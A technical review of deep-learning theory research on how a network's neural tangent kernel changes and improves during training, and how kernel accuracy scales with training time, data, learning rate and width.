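Fort and colleagues tested the second-order model on a ResNet20 without batch normalization, using both CIFAR datasets. It had lower error than the linear model at every switching epoch after the start of training. For both models, error began to fall only when the switch came after a particular epoch. Letting the kernel change a little after the switch, as the second-order model does, reduces error but doesn't replace the early training of the full network.

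Bai and colleagues used expansions up to the fourth order, always around the random starting weights. The linear models were typically 30% to 40% worse than the full networks, but the fourth-order models came within 10% for plain convolutional networks and 13% for wide residual ones. In a small convolutional network, third- and fourth-order training also changed the test outputs in much the same way as full training, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 throughout. The next few terms of the expansion therefore contain much of what the initial kernel misses. Fort and colleagues recover much of it by keeping the first-order model and moving the expansion point.

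Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using averages over the current batch, may complicate these results. It makes a network's output on one training image depend on the others in the batch, whereas the simple theory treats the output as a function of one input. Fort and colleagues repeated the low-rate comparison on a ResNet20 without batch normalization, trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The nonlinear advantage again shrank along with the error barrier. On the WideResNet and a plain six-layer convolutional network, they also found that the kernel changed quickly at first and slowly later. Across their networks, the basin was determined between 1% and 10% of the way through training.

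### Later repeats

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), who disagree with part of the interpretation, ran the closest replication in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet20 and VGG-16, an older convolutional design, on CIFAR-10. They switched to linearized training after different numbers of steps, and every run stopped at 10,000 steps in total. Test accuracy was generally higher when the switch came later, especially after step 2,000. They conclude that the slow kernel changes of the later phase still matter for performance.

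An earlier workshop version, *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), presents this as a correction to Fort and colleagues, whom it describes as treating the later kernel as approximately fixed. But Fort and colleagues report that the kernel keeps moving, and that its accuracy improves with later switches, up to epoch 30 to 90. With the usual batches of 128 images, 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10 is about 26 epochs, so the whole repeat falls within the period when the original experiment also shows improvement. Zhou and colleagues also don't report a run of the full network at a low learning rate. Their later switches add ordinary training and improve both the offset and the kernel, so we can't attribute the rise in accuracy to the kernel's movement alone.

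Zhou and colleagues found that, late in training, the distance between the kernel and an earlier reference kernel first grew and then levelled off. The distance between two checkpoints had the same ceiling whether they were close together or far apart in time. A kernel drifting steadily in one direction would keep getting further away. They describe the later kernel as confined to a narrow cone. The plateau suggests that some of the constant velocity in the original experiment is back-and-forth movement, which a velocity measured over 0.4 epochs includes along with progress. The workshop version includes a counterexample to this pattern, in which the kernel keeps changing with no clear second phase.

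A fast phase followed by a slow one also appears outside image classification. Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2025), in *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*, studied small networks that physicists use to infer the distribution of quarks and gluons inside the proton. The kernel changed considerably at first and then became nearly constant. After that, the network's output at any time is given by a formula linear in the data and the starting output, which is the offset. Physicists have good reason to keep the offset, because they want to know how much of the fitted curve comes from the data and how much from the network's starting point.

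No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the full experiment, with its successive switches and low-rate control, on transformers (the architecture behind language models) or on larger vision models. For large vision models, the error barrier gives a rough guide. Frankle and colleagues found that on ImageNet it disappears only at epoch 18 for ResNet-50 and epoch 28 for Inception-v3, 20% and 16% of the way through training. If the nonlinear advantage disappears with the barrier there too, a linearized ImageNet network would need far more than three epochs of ordinary training first. Depth may also matter. *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (2026) measures the same kernel distance between the start and end of training in convolutional networks, and finds that it generally grows as networks get deeper relative to their width.

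Existing work on transformers covers parts of this experiment. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the kernel of a vision transformer on ten training points for 800 epochs. Most of the change comes in the first 50 epochs, and the kernel looks settled by about epoch 200, but ten points are too few to draw conclusions about test accuracy. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) linearizes language models around their weights at the start of fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues measured barriers in BERT, a language model, after fine-tuning it from checkpoints at different stages of its original training. On two of the language tasks, the checkpoint trained the longest gave the largest barriers, the reverse of the trend in ResNet20. They did not linearize these models, so it is unknown whether the nonlinear advantage also grows there.

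## Small image classifiers, where the kernel improves before the network does

Long ran an experiment similar to Fort and colleagues', but without the offset, on three two-class problems: handwritten 3s versus 8s and 5s versus 6s from MNIST, and cats versus dogs from CIFAR-10.

The two main networks have about 100,000 weights each. One is a small VGG-style convolutional network, with two convolutional layers of 26 channels, a pooling step that shrinks the image, two convolutional layers of 52 channels, and another pooling step. The other is fully connected, with four hidden layers of 94 units. Long trained both with stochastic gradient descent at the Keras library's default settings, and computed the kernel after 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 200 epochs. All results are averages over ten runs, each with new starting weights and data ordering.

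Each problem has only 10,000 to 12,000 training images, so Long's networks have more than eight weights, and therefore more than eight gradient features, per image. The linearized LeNet, by contrast, had too few weights to fit its training data. Long's networks are also large enough for their tasks, since their test error barely improved between 60,000 and 100,000 weights.

### Why a maximum-margin classifier

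Long scores each kernel with a hard-margin SVM on the gradient features. The theoretical reason for this choice comes from *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019). A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) are homogeneous if they have no bias terms, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. For example, the two-input network $f(x) = a_1 w_1 x_1 + a_2 w_2 x_2$ is homogeneous of order 2.

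Differentiating $f_{c\theta}(x) = c^L f_\theta(x)$ with respect to $c$, and then setting $c = 1$, gives

$$\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x) = L\,f(x).$$

The output of a homogeneous network is therefore a linear function of its own gradient features, with coefficients $v = \theta/L$. The SVM is also a linear function of those features, but its $v$ is fitted without that constraint. If the SVM is more accurate than the network at some checkpoint, the gradient features already allow better classification than the network achieves with $\theta/L$.

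Lyu and Li prove that the two sets of coefficients eventually agree up to scale. Their theorem requires a homogeneous network, a loss with an exponential tail such as cross-entropy, very small training steps, and a training loss low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, making the weights larger always lowers the loss further, so their length grows without limit and only their direction matters. Lyu and Li track the normalized margin

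$$\bar\gamma = \min_i \frac{y_i f(x_i)}{\|\theta\|^L},$$

which measures how confidently the network classifies its hardest training example, after removing the effect of the weights' length. A smoothed version of this margin never decreases. Any direction in which the weights settle satisfies, at a suitable length, the first-order conditions for the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

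These conditions require $\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i \nabla_\theta f(x_i)$, where each $\lambda_i$ is nonnegative, and is zero unless $x_i$ is exactly at the margin. By the identity above, $\theta/L$ then satisfies the first-order conditions for the SVM on the network's own kernel. The SVM's problem is convex, so $\theta/L$ is its optimal solution, and in the limit the network and the SVM classify every input the same way. The weights may still not have the widest margin the architecture allows, because the network's own problem isn't convex.

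The theorem therefore concerns individual predictions, and it would also hold for a network with poor features and a poor kernel. It also describes a limit that real training approaches very slowly. The norm of the weights grows only as $(\log t)^{1/L}$ in training time $t$. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST at a constant learning rate, and its normalized margin was about 0.00018 and still rising after 10,000 epochs, whereas Long's networks train for 200. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell gave Lyu and Li a margin of about 0.0012 after the same 10,000 epochs.

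Keras also adds bias terms by default, which breaks exact homogeneity. According to *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025), Kunin et al. and Le and Jegelka extended the margin results in 2022 to networks with biases and residual connections. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves a similar theorem for networks that are close to homogeneous, but it requires a stronger condition on how well these networks separate the training data.

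The link to a kernel also depends on the training algorithm. In *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) study a family of algorithms that replace the ordinary geometry of the weights with another, for example to favour sparse solutions. These algorithms also approach a maximum-margin solution, sometimes exponentially slowly, but the resulting classifier is not in general an SVM with an ordinary kernel.

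### The kernel improves first

The SVM is much more accurate with a trained kernel than with the initial one, both for the fully connected network on the two MNIST problems and for the convolutional network on cats and dogs. Most of the improvement comes in the first few epochs. For much of training, the SVM also has a much lower test error than the network that supplied the kernel. The network eventually catches up, as Lyu and Li's theorem would suggest, although 200 epochs is far from the limit the theorem describes. Long describes much of training as learning a linear model over features that the network had mostly learned earlier.

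The convolutional network's initial kernel was already good on MNIST. Training seemed to improve it somewhat on 3s and 8s, but it had little room to improve on 5s and 6s. Convolution and pooling probably provide most of what is needed to classify these digits, because even with random weights they compare small patches of the image and tolerate small movements. On cats and dogs, the same architecture had a good kernel only after training.

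Early in training, the comparison between the kernel and its network favours the kernel, because the SVM runs until it has nearly found the widest margin, while the network at epoch 1 has seen each image only once. Long compares the SVM only with the network at the same checkpoint, whereas Fort and colleagues also trained the full network further from that checkpoint. Long's results therefore show that the SVM makes better use of the features than the network does at that point, but not that an SVM is the best way to finish training. The comparison between trained and initial kernels avoids this problem because Long fits both in the same way, but label reuse still affects it. Vyas and colleagues later checked how much by fitting kernels on fresh examples.

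Engel and colleagues found the same ordering with an even simpler classifier. Their network for telling 6s from 9s is fully connected, with 50 units per hidden layer, and they trained it for 20,000 steps of gradient descent on the full training set. To classify a test image $x$, they took the sign of

$$\sum_k y_k\,K(x,x_k),$$

so each training image votes for its own class in proportion to its similarity to $x$. This requires no fitting. It gives the same answer as a single full-batch gradient step on the linear model without the offset, starting from zero. The table gives test accuracy in percent, both for the full kernel and for the part of it that comes from each layer's weights.

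| Classifier | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Vote with first-layer part | 95.0 | 98.37 |
| Vote with second-layer part | 96.5 | 98.54 |
| Vote with third-layer part | 98.0 | 98.91 |
| Vote with last-layer part | 96.2 | 97.2 |
| Vote with full kernel | 98.56 | 98.96 |
| The network | 50 | 97.83 |

After training, the vote with the full kernel has an error rate of 1.04%, less than half the network's 2.17%. The network beat only the last-layer part of the kernel, although Engel and colleagues write that it ended up more accurate than all the kernels. They stopped training before the loss reached zero, so the network might have caught up later. The initial kernel already scores 98.56%, so this is another case where training could improve the kernel only a little.

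### Gradients or last-layer activations

A much cheaper kernel is available from the last hidden layer. If the network's output is $f(x) = w\cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ holds the activations of that layer, then the gradient with respect to $w$ is simply $h(x)$. The empirical NTK therefore splits into

$$K(x,x') = h(x)\cdot h(x') + \text{contributions from the earlier layers}.$$

The first term on its own is the last-layer kernel, whose infinite-width version is called the conjugate kernel. In Long's fully connected network, the last-layer kernel uses 94 features instead of the full kernel's roughly 100,000. If it always matched the full kernel, researchers could ignore the gradients and study the hidden activations.

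For the convolutional network on MNIST, the last-layer kernel and the full kernel are closely aligned both before and after training. SVM accuracy is usually similar when the kernels are similar, but on 5s and 6s the full kernel is more accurate despite the close alignment. For the fully connected network on MNIST, the last-layer kernel approximates the trained kernel poorly.

On cats and dogs the two kernels also differ, and the full kernel is more accurate for a while before the last-layer kernel catches up. This order makes sense because the gradients of the earlier layers can contain useful information before it reaches the last hidden layer. The network's output is a linear function of that last hidden layer, so the network can't classify well until the layer separates the classes.

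### What the kernel treats as similar

Long also tested which changes to an image the kernel is invariant to, using the cosine similarity between the gradients for an image and an altered copy, averaged over test images. A value of 1 means that the two are identical under the kernel, up to scale.

One alteration swaps the top left quarter of the image with the bottom right quarter, which keeps most small patches intact but destroys the overall shape. For the convolutional networks, including a larger one with about a million weights, training made the kernel less invariant to the swap, so the trained kernel depends more on the overall arrangement of the image. But for the fully connected network, invariance to the swap rose sharply after one epoch, then gradually declined and settled at a higher level than before training.

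This jump doesn't necessarily mean that the network had started to ignore the arrangement of the image, because cosine similarity also rises when the gradients for all images become more alike, and Long's measure doesn't subtract the similarity between unrelated images. In the two-input network, for example, when all four weights are 0.1, swapping the two input values leaves the output unchanged, since $f(2,1) = f(1,2) = 0.03$, and the cosine similarity between the two gradients is 0.80. Once the first pair of weights has grown to 0.7, the outputs are 0.99 and 0.51, so the swap now changes the output. Yet the cosine similarity has risen to 0.98, because the first input now dominates both gradients and is positive in both cases.

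The other alterations were small changes that shouldn't affect the class: a shift of one pixel, a rotation of a quarter of a radian (about 14 degrees), and a slight zoom. In most cases training made the kernel more invariant to them. Long also tried data augmentation, training the network on copies of the images randomly shifted by up to one pixel and rotated by up to 15 degrees. This improved test error but tended not to make the kernel more invariant than training without augmentation did. A network can learn to give an image and its shifted copy the same output without having similar gradients for the two.

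### Higher learning rates give better kernels

Networks often generalize better when trained with a large learning rate. The usual explanation is that large steps lead to wide, flat regions of the loss. Long tested another possibility, that large steps help the network learn better features.

Long trained the network to the same point at each learning rate, then scored its kernel. The rates ran from 0.001 to 0.1 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.04 on cats and dogs. Long describes the stopping point in one place as a training error of 0.01, which means the network misclassifies 1% of the training images. In another place it is a training loss of 0.01, which under cross-entropy means the network typically gives the correct class a probability of about 99%. Either rule prevents a network that learns faster from scoring better merely because it has fitted the training data more closely.

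Higher learning rates gave kernels with lower SVM test error. These kernels also depended more on the overall arrangement of the image. The last-layer kernel's accuracy was closest to the full kernel's at high rates, which Long takes as a sign that high rates produce better features near the output. Long writes in the abstract that kernels from higher learning rates are more invariant to small shifts, but describes them as less invariant when discussing the plots. The effect of learning rate on this invariance is unclear, but the result for test error doesn't depend on it.

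### The edge of stability

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability*, offer a mechanism for the effect of learning rate that involves the stability limit of gradient descent. With learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent is unstable when the largest curvature of the loss exceeds $2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2021 that this curvature usually rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, then oscillates around that value while the loss keeps falling overall. They called this the edge of stability.

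Under the squared loss averaged over $n$ examples, the largest curvature is close to the kernel matrix's largest eigenvalue divided by $n$, so a high learning rate limits both. Jiang and colleagues asked what happens to the kernel's eigenvectors, and in particular to the kernel's alignment with the labels.

Their main network is fully connected, with hidden layers of 128, 128 and 64 units. They trained it with full-batch gradient descent and the squared loss on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The runs started from the same weights and stopped at roughly the same training loss, but used different learning rates. With higher rates, kernel-target alignment was higher and more of the label vector lay along the kernel's leading eigenvectors. They found the same pattern in a small vision transformer, VGG-11, a ResNet20, and a small BERT language model fine-tuned on 1,024 film reviews.

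They then looked at when alignment rises within a single run. The table gives the totals of their measurements for periods when the largest curvature was falling and for periods when it was rising.

| Network | Steps with curvature falling | Change in alignment | Steps with curvature rising | Change in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 12 | +0.057 | 36 | −0.015 |
| Vision transformer | 55 | +0.021 | 240 | −0.010 |
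| VGG-11 | 9 | +0.127 | 27 | +0.016 |

In the first two networks, alignment rose while the curvature was falling and, on balance, fell slightly while the curvature was rising. In VGG-11, alignment rose in both periods, but more than twenty times as fast per step when the curvature was falling. These are single runs, and the periods are short. In the fully connected network, Jiang and colleagues measured alignment every three steps, so each period of falling curvature contains only one or two intervals between measurements.

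A linear network with two layers shows why the two might be connected. Write $X$ for the matrix of training inputs, with one column per example. After a brief early phase from small starting weights, the kernel matrix on the training examples is approximately

$$K = c^2\,X^\top X + v v^\top,$$

where $c$ is the size of the second layer's weights and $cv$ is the vector of the network's outputs. The first part measures how similar the raw inputs are and doesn't depend on the labels. The second part compares the network's outputs, so it becomes proportional to the perfectly aligned kernel $yy^\top$ as the network fits the labels.

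The curvature is roughly proportional to $c^2$. When it passes $2/\eta$, the error along the leading direction of the data changes sign at every step and grows. The growing error eventually reduces $c^2$ until training is stable again. Jiang and colleagues prove that a term proportional to $\eta^2$, which disappears when the steps are infinitely small, makes $v$ grow while $c^2$ falls from well above the limit. The label-dependent part of the kernel therefore grows relative to the other part.

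The effect is easiest to see at the end of training. Once the outputs equal the labels, $v = y/c$ and the kernel is

$$K = c^2\,X^\top X + \frac{1}{c^2}\,y y^\top.$$

Training is stable only if $c^2 \le 2n/(\eta\lambda_1)$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$. If training ends at this limit, doubling the learning rate halves $c^2$ and gives $yy^\top$ four times as much weight relative to $X^\top X$. If the learning rate is so low that training never reaches the limit, this effect is absent.

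For the nonlinear networks, Jiang and colleagues have evidence from an intervention as well as from the timing. They used a "central flow", a differential equation that follows gradient descent's path with the oscillations averaged out. It is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, plus a penalty on curvature whose strength depends on the learning rate. They picked three points along the fully connected network's central flow and continued from each without the penalty. Alignment was lower than on the path with the penalty. This is stronger evidence than the table because the two paths start from the same weights and differ only in the penalty.

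Jiang and colleagues measured alignment and the network's test loss. The loss was lower at higher learning rates after the same effective amount of training (steps times learning rate). They also tracked $y^\top K^{-1}y$, which appears in a known bound on test error, and found that a normalized version fell fastest while the curvature was falling. That bound comes from work on networks whose kernel stays fixed, so it doesn't directly apply to a kernel that training on the same labels has already changed. Long's SVM scores are more direct evidence that high learning rates make a kernel more accurate.

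It is less certain that the edge of stability explains Long's result. Long trained on small random batches, and with random batches the curvature doesn't reliably settle near $2/\eta$ or go through clear cycles. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their fully connected experiment with batches of 1,024 and 256 images, higher learning rates still gave higher alignment. But they could not check whether alignment rose fastest while the curvature was falling, because there were no distinct periods to compare.

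## How kernel accuracy grows with training time and with data

Fort et al. and Long evaluated their kernels on training sets of fixed size, so their results can't be used to test the claim that the kernel explains how a network's error falls with more data. Vyas et al. tested this claim by training networks and kernels on 500 to 64,000 examples. They also tracked the kernel's accuracy during training, which led them to doubt that it improves quickly for the first few epochs and slowly afterwards.

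### How fast error falls with more data

The main task is to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of images that a generative model produced to resemble CIFAR-10. The network is a Myrtle CNN, a small network with four convolutional layers of 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. Vyas and colleagues used the NTK parameterization so that the network, its initial kernel and the infinite-width NTK would become equivalent as the width grew. All three models used the squared loss, and the kernels had no offset. The scores are the lowest test errors reached during training.

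Each model's test error fell roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ is the data-scaling exponent. The last two columns follow from these exponents.

| Model | Exponent $\beta$ | Ten times more data divides error by | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 2.0 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 1.6 | 26 times as much |
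| Initial kernel | 0.185 | 1.5 | 42 times as much |

These differences compound, so two tenfold increases in data would divide the network's error by about 4.1 and the initial kernel's by about 2.3. A comparison at one training-set size can miss this, and can even favour the model that does worse with more data. On this task, the network doesn't beat the infinite-width NTK at the smallest training-set sizes, but does with more data.

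The exponents slightly overstate how much the error falls with more data. The network's error fell from 15.0% with 500 examples to 4.1% with 64,000, a factor of 3.7, whereas a pure power law with exponent 0.307 would give a factor of 4.4. Vyas and colleagues fitted the formula $A(1/n + \alpha)^\beta$, in which the constant $\alpha$ lets the error level off because a given network has a maximum possible accuracy. The exponent $\beta$ is the slope before the error levels off.

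The network kept its advantage in most variations of the experiment. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels in the first layer had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. The exponent was 0.294 when each gradient step used all the data and 0.310 without momentum. When training ran to convergence instead of stopping early, the exponent was 0.292 for the network and 0.219 for the infinite-width NTK. On a second task, deciding whether the digit in a photograph of a house number is odd or even, the exponents were 0.28 for the network, 0.22 for the infinite-width NTK and 0.19 for the initial kernel. Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion at the starting weights did not close the gap.

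The learning rate matters much more. Tripling the original rate raised the network's exponent to 0.333, while dividing it by ten lowered the exponent to 0.262. Dividing it by 1,000 lowered the exponent to 0.204, slightly worse than the infinite-width NTK's and only a little better than the initial kernel's. So most of the network's advantage in this setting depends on a reasonably high learning rate, which fits the finding of Long and of Jiang and colleagues that higher rates produce kernels better suited to the task.

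It is unclear whether the network would keep any advantage over the kernels if the learning rate were infinitely small. Vyas and colleagues could reach that limit only on an artificial task with 30 noisy inputs, where the label is the product of two hidden signs. The network still beat both kernels there at a single training size, though it did better at higher learning rates. They conclude that a high learning rate is important for performance but may not be necessary for beating the kernels.

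They claim only that this gap exists in some realistic settings, not that it appears for every dataset and architecture. They also compare each network only with its own kernels, so an unrelated kernel might do better. The title of the journal version, *Empirical Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* (2023), is narrower than the original, which referred to generalization as a whole.

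### Training on m examples, fitting on n

The initial kernel comes from an untrained network, so its poor exponent leaves open whether a trained kernel would do better. For $K_m(n)$, the kernel is again taken from a network trained on $m$ examples, and that kernel is then fitted on $n$ of those examples. Vyas and colleagues took each kernel at the point in training where the network's test error was lowest.

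When $m = n$, the kernel's error is very close to the network's at every training size tested. This agrees with Long's results for fully trained networks and extends them to a range of training sizes. The offset can't explain the close match, because the kernel model leaves it out.

Label reuse was the other possible explanation for the match between the kernels' errors and the network's. A network's gradients might contain information about the labels it was trained on, which would make those examples unusually easy to fit and the score unrepresentative. So Vyas and colleagues also fitted each kernel on $n$ fresh examples, written $K_n^F(n)$. The errors were again very similar to the network's, so label reuse doesn't explain the match.

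The fresh-data check doesn't show that the kernel needs as few labels as the network, because $K_n^F(n)$ uses $2n$ labels, half to shape the kernel and half to fit it. A network could have trained on all $2n$, and in these experiments going from 4,000 to 8,000 examples reduced the network's error from 8.1% to 6.6%. Counting $2n$ labels instead of $n$ doesn't change the exponent, because doubling every training size only changes the power law's constant factor.

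Vyas and colleagues expanded the network around its trained weights and kept only the second-order term, dropping both the offset and the first-order term that defines the kernel. Fitted on the same $n$ examples, this model also came very close to the network's error. The trained weights evidently hold enough information for more than one simplified model to recover the network's accuracy, which makes it harder to credit the NTK alone. The comparison covers only error rates, so it doesn't show whether these models make the same mistakes as the network.

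### Why a better kernel can have a worse exponent

$K_n(n)$ is a different kernel at every $n$. Vyas and colleagues found no point at which the kernel stopped improving as the network saw more data, so they could not freeze it and use it to explain the rest of the network's learning curve. When they fitted kernels on 500 examples and raised $m$ from 500 to about a million, the error kept falling. The number of labels used for fitting was constant, so the gain came from the kernel.

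They then froze the kernel at each of two values of $m$ and varied $n$, which gave exponents of 0.103 and 0.097. The text lists the values of $m$ as 16,000 and 64,000, but the plot's caption lists 32,000 instead of 64,000. Both frozen kernels had lower error than the initial kernel, but their exponents were only about half of its 0.185.

A kernel that already suits the task can have a smaller exponent, because the exponent measures how much a model gains from additional labels and such a kernel has less to gain. The two-input network $f(x) = a_1w_1x_1 + a_2w_2x_2$ is an extreme case. Its initial kernel predicts 0 at a test point after one label and reaches the correct value of 1 only after a second. Its trained kernel predicts 0.96 after the first label, so the second can add only 0.04.

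A Myrtle CNN trained on 16,000 examples had an error of 5.45%, and the frozen kernel from that network has about the same error when fitted on all 16,000. With an exponent of 0.103, we estimate the kernel's error at 500 labels to be about 7.8%, compared with 15.0% for a network trained on only 500 examples. The kernel's error therefore falls more slowly than the network's as the number of examples grows.

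*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different setting. There, a network of the best size has lower error than a full-width one but improves less with each extra example, because it doesn't fit directions that it can't learn from the available data.

If both power laws continued forever, the kernel with the steeper one would eventually have the lower error. Suppose the initial kernel has twice the frozen kernel's error at 500 labels. With exponents of 0.185 for the initial kernel and 0.103 for the frozen kernel, their errors would be equal at about 2.3 million labels, far more than the experiment used. Either curve could stop following its power law before then.

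The frozen kernel's exponent of 0.103 also does not account for the labels that shaped the kernel. A kernel frozen at $m = 16{,}000$ was shaped by all 16,000 labeled examples, even when it is then fitted on only 500, so the exponent does not measure how efficiently the whole procedure learns from data.

The frozen kernels still help explain why the network improves. Going from $n$ to $10n$ examples gives $K_n(n)$ both a better kernel and more labels to fit it with. If the error behaves roughly like $m^{-a}n^{-b}$, then the network's exponent is $a + b$. With $a + b$ near 0.3 and $b$ near 0.1, about two thirds of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from the better kernel. This is a rough estimate of what a fixed-kernel theory would miss. Vyas and colleagues point out that existing explanations of scaling laws assume a fixed representation of the data, whereas here the representation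 improves with more data.

### Is there an early change of pace?

Fort and colleagues found that most of the kernel's improvement comes in the first three or four epochs, and Long also found a large early gain. Vyas and colleagues computed the kernel at many points during a training run on 64,000 examples and fitted each version on the whole training set. They followed the run until the training error fell below 5%, at 32 epochs, and plotted test error against training time on log-log axes.

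The kernel hardly improved for about the first 140 batches, which is less than half an epoch. Meanwhile, the full network and the model using the initial kernel learned at almost the same pace, as they would in lazy training. Then their paces diverged, and the kernel began to improve. From then on, its error fell along a roughly straight line on the logarithmic plot, with no slowdown after the first few epochs. A plot with one point per epoch would not show the flat beginning.

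A straight line on these axes is a power law, and a power law looks very different on ordinary axes. Take a kernel whose error halves with every tenfold increase in training time:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error (%) | 20 | 16.2 | 12.3 | 10 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 5 |

Between epochs 1 and 10 the error falls by 10 points, or 1.1 points per epoch. Between epochs 10 and 100 it falls by 5 points, or less than 0.06 per epoch, which is about twenty times slower. Each tenfold increase in training time halves the error, so the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, even though it looks like a fast phase followed by a slow one on linear axes.

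The position of the apparent bend depends on how many epochs are plotted, so it doesn't mark a special moment in training. If we plotted the same power law up to epoch 10 and then up to epoch 1,000, the bend would appear at about the same place in both pictures, but a hundred times later in training in the second. Vyas and colleagues therefore consider their results compatible with the earlier measurements but reject the description "phase transition".

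Which description is better depends on its use. A few epochs of training are enough to get a fairly accurate kernel with little compute, since most of the gain in percentage points comes by then. Explaining the network's final accuracy requires a kernel from later in training, because going from 10% to 5% error halves the remaining mistakes, just as going from 20% to 10% did.

Some of the evidence for an early change doesn't depend on the choice of axes, though. In Fort and colleagues' runs, the error barrier and the nonlinear advantage also vanished within the first few epochs, and neither result relies on the shape of an error curve. The basin could be determined in those epochs while the kernel's accuracy continues to follow the same power law.

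The evidence for a straight line is also limited. It covers only about 140 to 12,000 batches, slightly less than two factors of ten, and a modest change in slope would be hard to see over that range. Fort and colleagues also mainly used a ResNet20 with batch normalization, whereas the Myrtle CNN here doesn't use it. The house-number task did give a similar result, with the kernel improving for most of training.

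Vyas and colleagues also measured data scaling for kernels taken after 0, 3,308 and 11,861 batches. The network had a better scaling exponent than all of them. So taking the kernel at a fixed time has the same drawback as training it on a fixed number of examples.

Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026), in *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, made a related comparison outside image classification. They used simulated data with a known answer to reconstruct a function that describes the difference between up and down quarks in the proton. They linearized a network at epochs 0, 100 and 5,000 and fitted each version to the same data. Linearizing at epoch 100 instead of epoch 0 gave most of the improvement in the central prediction, and training further before linearizing mainly changed the uncertainty outside the range of the data.

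That result is consistent with both sides of the dispute. On a logarithmic scale, epoch 100 is already just over halfway from epoch 1 to epoch 5,000. Elmer and colleagues also use only one network, and they keep its output as the starting prediction, so the improvement isn't due to the kernel alone.

### Kernels that keep changing late in training

Other recent work measures the kernel itself instead of its accuracy. The simplest quantity is the trace, the sum of the kernel matrix's diagonal entries, which reflects how strongly the outputs respond to small weight changes. *Collective variables of neural networks* (Tovey, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2024) tracked the trace at every epoch for dense and convolutional networks, transformers and several other designs. The trace grew during training in each study, often in step with the fall in the loss.

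A growing trace does not show that a kernel is becoming more accurate. Multiplying a kernel by a constant greater than one speeds up gradient descent but leaves the final kernel regression unchanged, because the constant cancels in $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y$. Growth may also come partly from the cross-entropy loss, which made the kernel drift even in the wide network studied in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*. Vyas and colleagues used the squared loss, which avoids this complication.

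Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, separate the kernel's size from where in its spectrum learning takes place. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. For very small gradient steps, the loss falls at the rate

$$g^\top K g = \|g\|^2 \cdot \mathrm{Tr}(K)\cdot \chi, \qquad \chi = \frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(K)}.$$

The spectral position, $\chi$, is higher the more the remaining error lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. It resembles kernel-target alignment, but uses the remaining error instead of the labels. Every quantity in the formula can be computed from gradients without building the kernel matrix, which makes the measurement practical for language models.

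In Llama 2 models of several sizes, trained on short stories and on predicting the next pixel of CIFAR-5m images, the spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It fell further in larger models, which also reached lower losses. The trace kept rising, which offset roughly a factor of ten of that fall. In comparison runs that trained only the last layer, the trace stayed constant, as it must when the kernel is fixed.

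These measurements extend the evidence for late kernel change to transformers and cover training in which the model sees each example only once. The rising trace is a clearer sign that the kernel itself is changing than the falling spectral position, which would also occur with a fixed kernel because the network learns the directions with large eigenvalues first. Nikolaou and colleagues did not test how accurate a kernel method using the changed kernel would be. They also saw occasional sudden drops in spectral position, which they interpret as reorganizations of the features. If so, progress isn't always as smooth as a power law suggests.

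*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* treats its vision transformer's kernel as stable because images of the ten-by-ten matrix look virtually identical from epoch 219 to epoch 799. Training time grows less than fourfold between those epochs, so a kernel improving along a slow power law would change little, and small changes are hard to see in such images.

### Very wide networks lose their advantage

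The network has a better exponent than the infinite-width NTK, but the two must agree at infinite width under the NTK parameterization, so the network's advantage must eventually disappear as the network widens. Vyas and colleagues looked for this by fixing the training set at 4,000 dog and horse images and varying the width of the Myrtle CNN up to 1,024. The network's error first fell with width, then rose toward that of the infinite-width NTK. The initial kernel's error started above that of the infinite-width NTK and fell toward it as the width grew.

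The rise was clearer on the house-number task, where a smaller training set of 1,000 images made it practical to train networks with widths up to 4,096. A fully connected network on the artificial task followed the same pattern. The narrower networks did better because their kernels could adapt to the task, an ability that fades as width grows. Trouble fitting the training data doesn't explain the difference, since all these networks could fit it perfectly.

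This result applies to the NTK parameterization, not to large models in general. Under the maximal update parameterization, the hidden layers keep learning as the width grows. Even under the NTK parameterization, a large network can be far from the infinite-width limit. Vyas and colleagues note that the equivalence applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but nearly all practical networks are much narrower than that.

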